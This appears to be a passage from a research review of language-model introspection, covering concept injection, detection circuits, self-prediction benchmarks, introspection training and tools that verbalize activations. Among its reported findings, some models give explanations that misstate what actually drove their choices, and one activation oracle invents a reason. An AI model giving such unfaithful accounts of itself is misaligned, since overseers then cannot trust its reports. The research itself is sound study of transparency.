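- The researchers replaced the "Ok" with which the model acknowledges the instructions with the planted word, such as "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%. Its detection rate never rose by more than about 11 percentage points at any layer.
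- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They looked at when the guess came. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. This is what we'd expect if continued steering gradually pushes the model towards the right word.

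Some of the detections are doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, an injected Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The question about its own injected thoughts still got more "yes" answers than any of these, so there seems to be a real effect beyond the false claims.

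The experiments are good evidence that these models can detect a change without identifying it, but not that a planted concept's content is never available for report. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B still carried information about which concept researchers had planted after the injection stopped, and Claude could name concepts that researchers injected through the J-space on the user's message. Lederman and Mahowald respond to the Qwen finding by arguing that stored information can influence an answer without the model recognising it. Detecting a change without correctly identifying the concept is still of little use to someone who wants to know which bridge entity a model used.

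### How a change turns into a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. They looked at features of the MLPs, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for the rabbit couplet, and found two groups that matter for detection.

The first group, called evidence carriers, contains hundreds of thousands of features, which are most common just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in a particular direction. Some are related to the planted concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to general things like interjections.

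The second group, the gates, comes later in the network. Gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and they make the model more likely to answer "No". Evidence carriers suppress them. Detection therefore works more by removing a default "No" than by producing a "yes" signal.

The researchers tested this by resetting 200 gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept after the researchers had written "Yes" for it fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

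They also found evidence against the idea that some concepts simply push the model towards "yes". Subtracting one concept vector from another gives a direction, and reversing the order gives the opposite direction. If a single "yes" direction were responsible, at most one of the two could trigger a detection. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both directions triggered a detection 23.3% of the time.

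So the mechanism seems to respond to many different disturbances. Macar and colleagues also made it much more sensitive by training a single vector and adding it to the model's activations in every trial. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts the vector hadn't been trained on, with no false alarms. They interpret this as a sign that the model has more ability than it normally shows. However, they trained the vector on reports of injected thoughts, so the gain may not extend to other reports.

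#### A stage that decides whether to report

Attention had little effect on detection in Gemma 3 27B, but Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found that it played a larger role in a different task. They showed three small models ten labelled words and planted a concept on one of the words or on none. The model had to give the label of the changed word or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model couldn't draw on text it had already written and no other model was needed as a judge. They averaged the results over six ways of labelling the words.

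| Model | Picks the right word after an injection | Picks a word when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

The hit rates are for concepts that had already worked well in a trial run, so they'd be lower for a random selection.

In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which word it picks. The researchers gave the gate heads their output from an injection at one word and the router heads their output from an injection at another. The model chose the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal output made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still had the correct location. A model can therefore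 contain the information needed for a correct report without making that report.

The two studies' findings about attention probably differ because the disturbance was in different places. Zou and colleagues note that their task requires the model to carry information from one position to another, which is what attention does. In the Gemma 3 27B experiments, the injection continued during the reply, so the disturbance was already present where the model answered.

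Zou and colleagues also asked why models report some concepts more accurately than others. Injecting the better-reported concepts changed the gate heads' keys more, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. The heads' queries responded more strongly to those changes, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. Whether a model reports a change thus seems to depend on both its size and how well it fits what these heads respond to.

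### A benchmark on which no model could report the change

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, from August 2026, is the largest negative result, with over 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven families. The models have about 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara took questions from twelve benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, arithmetic and programming, and altered part of the model's computation while it processed them. The model then had to say whether anything had changed.

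An answer counted as a report of the planted change only if it beat three controls. In the first, Ferrara changed nothing. In the second, Ferrara applied a random disturbance to test whether the model was reporting the specific change or just general disruption. In the third, an unaltered copy of the model answered the same questions after seeing only the visible text.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from the two most heavily tested models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, but the models' activations gave a different result.

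| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's own answers | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Accuracy of a probe at the altered layer, 16 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of probes at layers 20 and 24 | No errors | No errors |

Each probe was tested on only 48 cases, so a probe that made no errors may still be imperfect. But Ferrara also retrained each probe 200 times on shuffled labels, and none of the retrained versions did as well as the original. The information was therefore still in the activations several layers after the change.

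The test can also detect a successful report. The copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples correctly classified all 200 new runs, 100 of each kind. Another 19,520 measurements on three models, with changes to other components and at layers from 8 to 31, led to the same negative conclusion for models without this training.

#### How much the negative result covers

Ferrara calculates that the models' advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, but the true uncertainty is greater than this bound suggests. Many answers weren't in the required format, and Ferrara dropped those pairs. Counting such answers as no evidence of a change would reverse the sign of the pooled effect and make it about thirty times larger, although neither way of scoring shows a useful ability.

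Qwen2.5-7B nearly always said that nothing had changed, and a constant answer scores 0.5 whatever the model has detected. But its confidence was lower after a change, with an AUROC of 0.647. This resembles the Qwen-32B experiment, in which the model kept saying "no" while the probability of "yes" shifted. The benchmark shows that the models' plain answers, which are what matter to a user, are uninformative, but some of the signal may get further through the model than those answers suggest.

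The random control was also weaker than planned. Ferrara wanted it to disrupt the output as much as the real change did, but achieved this only for Qwen2.5-7B. This would be a serious problem if the result were positive, but it matters less here because the models couldn't even tell a changed run from an unchanged one.

The contrast with the noise experiments is harder to explain. Fornasiere and colleagues mostly tested larger models, and they disturbed every layer over a whole sentence, at a strength they chose for each model. Ferrara mostly altered one layer during an ordinary benchmark question. A change that a trained probe can detect may still be far too faint for a model that hasn't been trained to detect it.

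### Information that is easy to find

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, planted a vector in one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe at different stages of training. The table shows the results when they planted the vector in the first layer, at four times the length of a typical activation there.

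| Training stage | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing the location would be right 11.1% of the time. Early in training, the location was almost perfectly readable, but the model couldn't report it at all. Later in training, the model could report it without having been trained as an assistant.

Even before training, with random weights in the network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In a separate test without any question, Rubin and colleagues could still find the changed sentence above chance from a position 256 tokens after the list. A random network has no self-knowledge, but its architecture lets attention carry traces of earlier tokens forward, and these traces are larger when the disturbance is larger.

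This makes the probe results in Ferrara's benchmark less remarkable, since a planted change in the activations is easy to find. Similarly, a model that names the right sentence has learned to use a conspicuous trace, but it may not be able to inspect the rest of its computation. The results also depend on where the vector is planted. The released model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers planted the vector at layer 6 instead of the first layer.

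### From planted states to natural ones

Lindsey warns that it's unclear how injection results translate to more natural conditions. The most important difference is that a planted vector doesn't belong in its context. "Bread" has nothing to do with a question about injected thoughts, and the alarm in Gemma responds to such mismatches. But a model should represent Texas when someone asks about the state containing Dallas, so the alarm shouldn't respond, and "no" would be the correct answer to a question about injected thoughts. Opus 4.1's 20% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often it could report Texas.

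Planted vectors are also strong. Rubin and colleagues added one four times as long as a typical activation. A bridge entity in Claude is only one of the concepts in the J-space, which is a small part of the activation. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the bridge entity is clearly much weaker than the injection. A model that misses most strong injections might well miss a weak natural state.

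The reports also differ in content. Saying "something changed in sentence 4" requires a model to detect and locate a disturbance, while saying "I used Texas to find Austin" requires it to identify the right concept and the role that concept played. A model could detect every injection and still fail to name any bridge entity, such as Texas. It could also name bridge entities correctly but fail every injection test, if it can read the stored activation for Texas but has no way to detect unusual states.

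Natural states may be easier to report in one respect, because the model produces them itself in a form that its later layers have learned to use. A vector taken from "Tell me about bread" and added to a different text may fit those layers less well, and Zou and colleagues found that fit matters. Nobody can tell from the injection results alone whether this advantage outweighs the lower strength of natural states.

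The forced-word task is probably the most informative about natural states. Without any injection, Claude usually reported correctly that it hadn't meant to say "bread", and the injection showed that this report depended on earlier activations. Reporting a planned rhyme would be similar, since the report would again have to depend on what the model was about to say.

Researchers could make planted states more like natural ones. In the Lake Titicaca test, they could take the activation for Bolivia from a run in which the model arrives at Bolivia by itself, and use it at its normal strength to replace the activation for Peru. They could then repeat the test at higher strengths to find when the model begins to report Bolivia. If that happens only at several times the natural strength, the model's success with planted states would be weak evidence that it can report its ordinary reasoning.

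## Whether a model knows more about itself than an outside observer

When researchers plant an internal state in a model and keep the text fixed, the text can't reveal the answer, though in ordinary use it often does. A model that reports "Texas" as an intermediate step may be reading its earlier internal state, but anyone who sees the word "Dallas" could give the same answer. To measure how much the text reveals, researchers can ask a different model that sees the same text but not the first model's activations. The first model's report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than what the second model can infer.

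The result depends heavily on which model serves as the outside observer. If the observer is weak, almost any report will look like self-knowledge. A strong observer may still do worse than the first model because it has never seen how that model behaves. A second copy of the same model isn't an outside observer, since it produces the same activations from the same text.

### Predicting one's own answers

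In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained the outside observer to address its unfamiliarity with the model. They asked models about answers the models hadn't given yet. For example, a model might see the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to name the second character of the reply it would give if asked for the next country. If it would reply "Togo", the correct answer is "o". The models had to answer without written reasoning.

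The models were bad at predicting their own behaviour at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, not much better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. These are the results on datasets that neither group had trained on.

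| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own predictions | The outsider's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one being more capable. A lack of data doesn't explain the gap either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples.

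In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this changed how it answered other questions. Its predictions of its own answers to those questions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. This makes it less likely that the model had only memorised facts about itself.

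The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply or the name of a story's main character, and GPT-4o failed even at predicting the third word of its output. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

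Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain the failures, since a model can't work out a whole story in one forward pass. An outsider can't simulate the model this way because it would have to run a different network. But self-simulation re-derives the answer, so it can give a model an advantage over outsiders without giving it any information about a computation it has already done.

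### Explanations from newer models

Outsiders also do worse at explaining a model's decisions, according to Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

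(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. The models' own explanations scored between 11% and 37%. They were more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

This is good evidence that explanations carry information specific to the model, but it doesn't show where that information comes from. A model that considers age important will tend both to mention age and to change its answer when the age changes. It could base its explanation on that general opinion, without looking back at how it reached this answer. The researchers also put some explanations before the answer and others after it, so the earlier ones could have influenced the answers they explain.

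Some explanations were misleading. In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men.

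Other comparisons have found no advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the same work showed that most of the apparent advantage came from similarity between models. A model may therefore seem to know itself when it knows something that all models of its type share.

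### Knowing what one will say and knowing how

A model could predict all its answers correctly and still be unable to explain how it produces any of them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues formalize this distinction in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π(a|s) for a model's policy, the probability that it produces the word *a* after the text *s*. Policy introspection means correctly computing some property of π, such as the second word of the reply. Mechanistic introspection means computing a property that also depends on θ, the network's parameters, such as a fact about its activations or circuits.

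A model can make statements about its policy, such as "My next line will end in 'rabbit'", or about its mechanism, such as "I chose 'rabbit' before I started the line". Only statements about the mechanism describe hidden reasoning, but most outsider tests use statements about the policy because researchers can check them just by letting the model write.

The benchmark in *Me, Myself, and π* also covers only policy introspection. Besides the word-prediction task, it includes one in which a model must work out which of several paraphrased questions led to a given reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not been trained on the ones they were predicting, so part of the gap could come from unfamiliarity. Binder and colleagues' comparison is stronger in this respect.

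In another task, a model had to predict, without writing any reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it could reason first. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. The researchers interpret this as the model having access to its long-term behaviour. But asking for a considered choice might simply make the model consider the dilemma more carefully, and the researchers' own explanation suggests this too. Qwen3-32B spread its attention more widely over the dilemma when it had to predict its choice, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis.

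### Reporting preferences that nobody has stated

Plunkett and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to studying mechanism by asking models what drives their decisions. Their experiment used fictitious characters, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos according to five hidden weights, for attributes such as size and ceiling height. They drew each weight at random between −100 and 100, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters.

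The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they had learned (.54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini). The researchers estimated the learned weights from the models' new choices.

Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have relied on common sense to report them. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was equally likely to prefer low ones. Reports from models without the fine-tuning had correlations of only .10 and −.01 with the learned weights. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because the choices and the reports were in separate conversations.

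But an outsider who had seen the 5,000 training choices could do this task by using a standard regression to recover the weights, which is essentially how the researchers measured what the models had learned. Binder and colleagues count a fact as introspective only if it can't be inferred from the model's training data, so these reports don't clearly count under their definition. The reports show that the models could state a rule they had only seen in use, but not that the models had observed themselves applying it.

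Fine-tuning may also have stored the preferences twice, once as a tendency to choose low ceilings and once as a tendency to say that Macbeth likes them, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain that a model that has stored the fact "I am risk-seeking" may be right in familiar situations, but training can't store such a fact for every situation. If the model behaves differently in a new situation, the stored description will be wrong, whereas a report that depends on the current state could still be right. They call it causal bypassing when an intervention changes a report without going through the state that the report describes.

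#### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues, whose models learned to choose well long before they reported accurately, also tested whether choices and reports rely on the same stored preferences. If they do, the parts of the network that matter for one should also matter for the other. A model could easily have one without the other if the two had separate causes.

For this they used their 32 pairs of models, each with one that reported accurately and one that didn't. Each model had learned one new character through an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen network. They scored every part of the adapter by how much it contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They measured how similar the two sets of scores were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models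 and 0.08 for the others.

They also tested this by keeping only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task, switching off the rest, and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This result weakens the objection that the models had merely learned a separate description of themselves, because preferences stored twice in unrelated places wouldn't produce it.

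The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle be useful where nobody can check a model's report. So far it works only for groups of models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate model with a low score might be producing correct answers through an unrelated mechanism. They tested only simple preferences learned through adapters. A shared store of preferences is also not a record of a particular decision. A model can look up that Macbeth prefers low ceilings both when it chooses and when it reports, without the report describing what happened during a given choice.

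### When the input is enough

A model can pass some tests that seem to require access to its activations without having that access. Singh and colleagues require that the model monitor its state as such and that its report depend on something the input doesn't reveal. They re-examined three experiments and found that two didn't meet even the second condition.

In the first of these, Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short sentences describing behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They assigned each sentence one of two labels, depending on where the model's activation for it lay along a chosen direction. The model then saw a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, labelling the new sentence correctly looked like self-monitoring.

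Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the labels from the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. The embeddings contain nothing the model has computed about the sentence. Given the same number of examples, the probe matched or beat the model. In one version, the direction separated ethical from unethical behaviour. When the researchers shuffled the labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer had a clear meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

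The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, tested cases where the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, such as a text claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations represented each belief. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the learned fact and 42% for the false claim. Probes given only the embeddings for words like "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%, although their input didn't indicate that there was a conflict.

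A probe that matches the model shows that the input contains enough information to do the task, but not that the model used only that information. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test. If models can report only a small part of their activations, as the J-space experiments suggest, we'd expect them to fail on an arbitrary direction even if they can report meaningful states. The results remove the evidence for introspection in these tasks, which is all Singh and colleagues conclude, but they don't show that models can't introspect.

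Their third case was Lindsey's test of injected thoughts, where the model can't infer the answer from the input. To find out what the model was detecting, they added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt said "You are obsessed with X", where X was a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever caused it.

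Zou and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, arguing that the two separate stages they found support a functional kind of metacognition. One stage determines whether the model reports a change, and the other determines which change it reports. This finding provides some of the evidence about internal organisation that Singh and colleagues ask for. But a mechanism that detects anything unusual could have the same two stages. It would help to know whether an odd sentence in the prompt triggers the same attention heads as an injection does.

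*Counterfactual Self Reports Not Well Posed* (2026) proposes a check that keeps the intervention on the model fixed and changes only the worked examples in the prompt. If the model then reports a different cause, the examples, rather than its internal state, were determining the answer.

### Training models to report better

A model may fail to report an internal state because it has never learned how. Researchers need correct answers to train it, but nobody knows them for most internal states. Existing methods get around this problem in different ways, and they differ in how well the skill generalizes.

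#### Planted states and preferences

The simplest way to check a model's self-report is to ask about something the researchers planted themselves. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, planted a concept vector in one of ten sentences and trained Llama models to say which one. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across layers and vector strengths rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 16.8% to 28.3%. Training worked best when the researchers varied the layer where they planted the vector, and it worked much better with meaningful concepts than with random noise.

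Hahami and colleagues report that the skill carried over to identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task the models hadn't practised. The small model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although it reached 100% at the best settings. The larger models improved by only a few points. Both tasks involve injected vectors, so the results don't show that the training helps a model report its ordinary reasoning.

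Training on the random preferences generalized better. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini. They then tested the models on new characters with no trained preferences, where the models chose as they thought each character would. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore become better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, but all the tests involved the same kind of weighted choice.

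*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies the same idea to habits. The researchers trained many versions of a model, each with a known quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these versions describe its quirk. According to Anthropic, the adapter also worked on behaviours and training methods very different from those it was trained on. The method could be very useful for finding out what a model has learned, but a lasting habit isn't a step in a particular computation. *Introspection Adapters* leaves open whether the method produces introspection in the strict sense.

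#### Answers from interpretability tools

Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing research tools to produce the answer key. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about Llama 3.1 8B:

- What kind of text activates a given feature? The key was a description written by an automated tool.
- What happens to the output if an activation is replaced with one from another prompt? The researchers made the replacement and recorded the result.
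- What happens if part of the input, such as a hint, is removed? They ran the model again without it.

For the first question, the researchers inserted the feature's direction into the explaining model as if it were a word. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with several outsiders given the same direction and training. The table gives two scores out of 100. One measures how close the description is to the key for features not used in training. The other measures how well a description predicts when a whole activation pattern, a type of input not in the training data, will recur.

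| Explaining model | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model being explained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training greatly improved the model's explanations of new features. The skill carried over to whole activations, but the gain was much smaller. The model also explained itself better than the larger Llama or the unrelated Qwen explained it, an advantage Li and colleagues call privileged access.

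But the older Llama 3 8B did just as well. Similar internal representations seem to help, and the model shares these with its close relatives. The outsiders with activations of a different size also had to learn a translation before they could use the directions. Training that translation in advance raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to the 33.8 in the table. An outsider with a good enough translation might close the gap completely. The result still suggests that a model or a close relative is a convenient tool for reading the model's activations. However, the researchers give the explaining model the state, whereas a model answering a user's question about an earlier step would have to find that state in its own processing.

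The answer key can't be better than the tools that produced it, so if a tool misses a step, the model learns to leave it out. But some evidence suggests that models don't just copy the key. In *Introspective Coupling*, models that learned to explain the predictions of similar models often gave explanations that fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained to explain. This happened only when the two behaviours stayed similar enough throughout training.

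#### Changing the state during training

A model can also learn to give correct reports for the wrong reason. If an internal signal is usually higher for longer sentences, a model trained to report the signal's level could score well by judging the sentence's length instead. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues that found this kind of reliance on correlated information and found that training on interventions reduces it. In an intervention, researchers change the signal but not the sentence, so length no longer predicts the right answer and only reports that follow the signal itself score well. Such training makes reports about the trained signals more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to report signals it wasn't trained on.

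### The outsider test for a rhyme and for Texas

For a planned rhyme, researchers could add an outside observer like Binder and colleagues' to the test proposed earlier. They would fine-tune a second model on thousands of the first model's couplets and have it guess the end words of new ones. First lines ending in a common sound such as "-ight" would work well, because the first model could complete the rhyme with "night", "light", "fight" or many other words.

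If the model is right 60% of the time and the outsider 35%, the model has access to something the outsider lacks. It might still be simulating its choice when asked, as in the "Fuji" example, so only the steered copies in that test could show whether it had already chosen the word. If the model does no better than the outsider, it may have had no plan to report.

The test is much less useful for "I went through Texas". In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model correctly says that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, but this isn't introspective because many models would say the same. Any capable outsider also knows that Dallas is in Texas, and the model can't beat an outsider that is always right, even if its report does come from its earlier state. A tie therefore doesn't show where the report came from.

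Researchers could learn more by asking about something on which models differ, such as whether the model used the middle step or took a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They could find out which it did on each question by swapping the middle step for another and checking whether the answer changes to match. An outsider could still make a reasonable guess, since shortcuts are more likely for places that often appear together in texts. To show that it knows more about itself than an outsider does, the model would have to be right more often than such guesses across many questions.

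The question about Lake Titicaca avoids the problem, because the visible text is the same whether the hidden country is Peru or Bolivia. If researchers swap the country in half the runs, an outsider can't be right more than half the time on average, and neither can a model that re-derives the country from the text. A score of 70% over enough runs would therefore show that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations.

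## What self-report can add to transparency

Only people who can change a model's activations can run the Lake Titicaca test, and they can usually read the activations too, so they may not need to ask the model anything. Some tools now turn activations into ordinary sentences, which resemble self-reports but don't depend on the model's answer to a question. How much a self-report adds depends partly on how good these tools are.

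### Tools that put activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation from another model and writes a short description of it. It doesn't see the text that produced the activation. Training one is difficult because nobody has correct descriptions to train it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, addressed this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together, the two models form a natural language autoencoder.

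If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training lowers the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

A description that leaves out something important leads to a worse reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The researchers measure the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

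This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When both models started as plain copies of the model under study, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had told Opus to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The verbalizer therefore learns its style from Opus's guesses about a model's thoughts, and later training has to correct any errors in those guesses.

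To test whether the descriptions matter, the researchers returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They took the description of the newline after "grab it" and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the newline. About half the time, the next line then ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

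The edit contains the word "mouse", so it may have just made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, odd numbers became much more common. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

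An activation oracle also reads activations, but it answers a question about them. It is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles on conversations with known properties, on yes-or-no questions about a text, and on predicting the text around an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what the oracle can put into words, so a concept can be present in an activation even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

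Oracles also share some weaknesses with the models they read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, made up a reason involving a memorable brand name. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can also rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Its answer would then show only what a reader could have worked out from the text.

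### Whether a verbalizer can recover a chain of steps

A description that mentions a single concept, such as a rabbit, at the right moment is useful, but hidden reasoning often has several steps. In 2026, researchers tested whether the public verbalizers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B could recover such steps. They used about 900 competition maths problems, roughly two thirds from US middle schools and the rest from Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately. Each model's verbalizer described the activation at the last position before the answer, and another model graded the description.

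Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. The table therefore covers the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong.

| What the description contains | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, possibly among others | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
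| At least a hint of steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of steps | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points, and the description included the formula, an intermediate value and the answer. The Qwen verbalizer was much worse than the other two.

The gap between right and wrong answers is a bad sign for auditing, because people most want to see the steps when something has gone wrong. Only 6% of the descriptions for Gemma's wrong answers and 3% of those for Llama's even hinted at a mistake that might explain the answer. The gap could also mean that the verbalizer makes up the steps. If it can recover the problem and guess the answer, it can more easily invent steps that lead to a correct answer than to a wrong one.

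The researchers couldn't rule this out. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten fakes let the reconstructor rebuild the activation about as well as the real description did. They also varied the price of a can of soup in one problem. For all three models, the average activation across the variants was closer to the originals than the rebuilt activations were. A description can therefore convey the kind of problem the model is solving but be too imprecise to reflect changes in the numbers.

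One description seemed to explain an error by suggesting that Gemma was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime", which was the wrong answer it gave. Steering with the difference between this description and a version without the mistake made Gemma answer correctly. But a steering vector made in the same way from another problem also worked 17% of the time, and Claude Opus guessed the mistake without seeing the description.

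Low scores don't necessarily mean the verbalizers failed. These models may do little multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps, and they may not have settled on an answer at the layer the verbalizer reads, about two thirds of the way up. We also can't tell from these results how well Anthropic's verbalizers would do on its much stronger models.

### Asking compared with reading

The table compares a question to the model with the main ways of reading its activations.

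| Method | Access needed | Cost of use | Result | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A chat window | One short reply | An answer to any question | A plausible account inferred from the text |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Very low | One property chosen in advance | Detecting something that merely goes along with the property |
| Jacobian lens | Activations and weights | Low | A list of words | Leaving out how the concepts are related |
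| Verbalizer | Activations and a specially trained model | About 500 tokens per activation | An unprompted description | Invented details |
| Oracle | Activations and a specially trained model | One reply per question | An answer to a chosen question | A guess suggested by the question |

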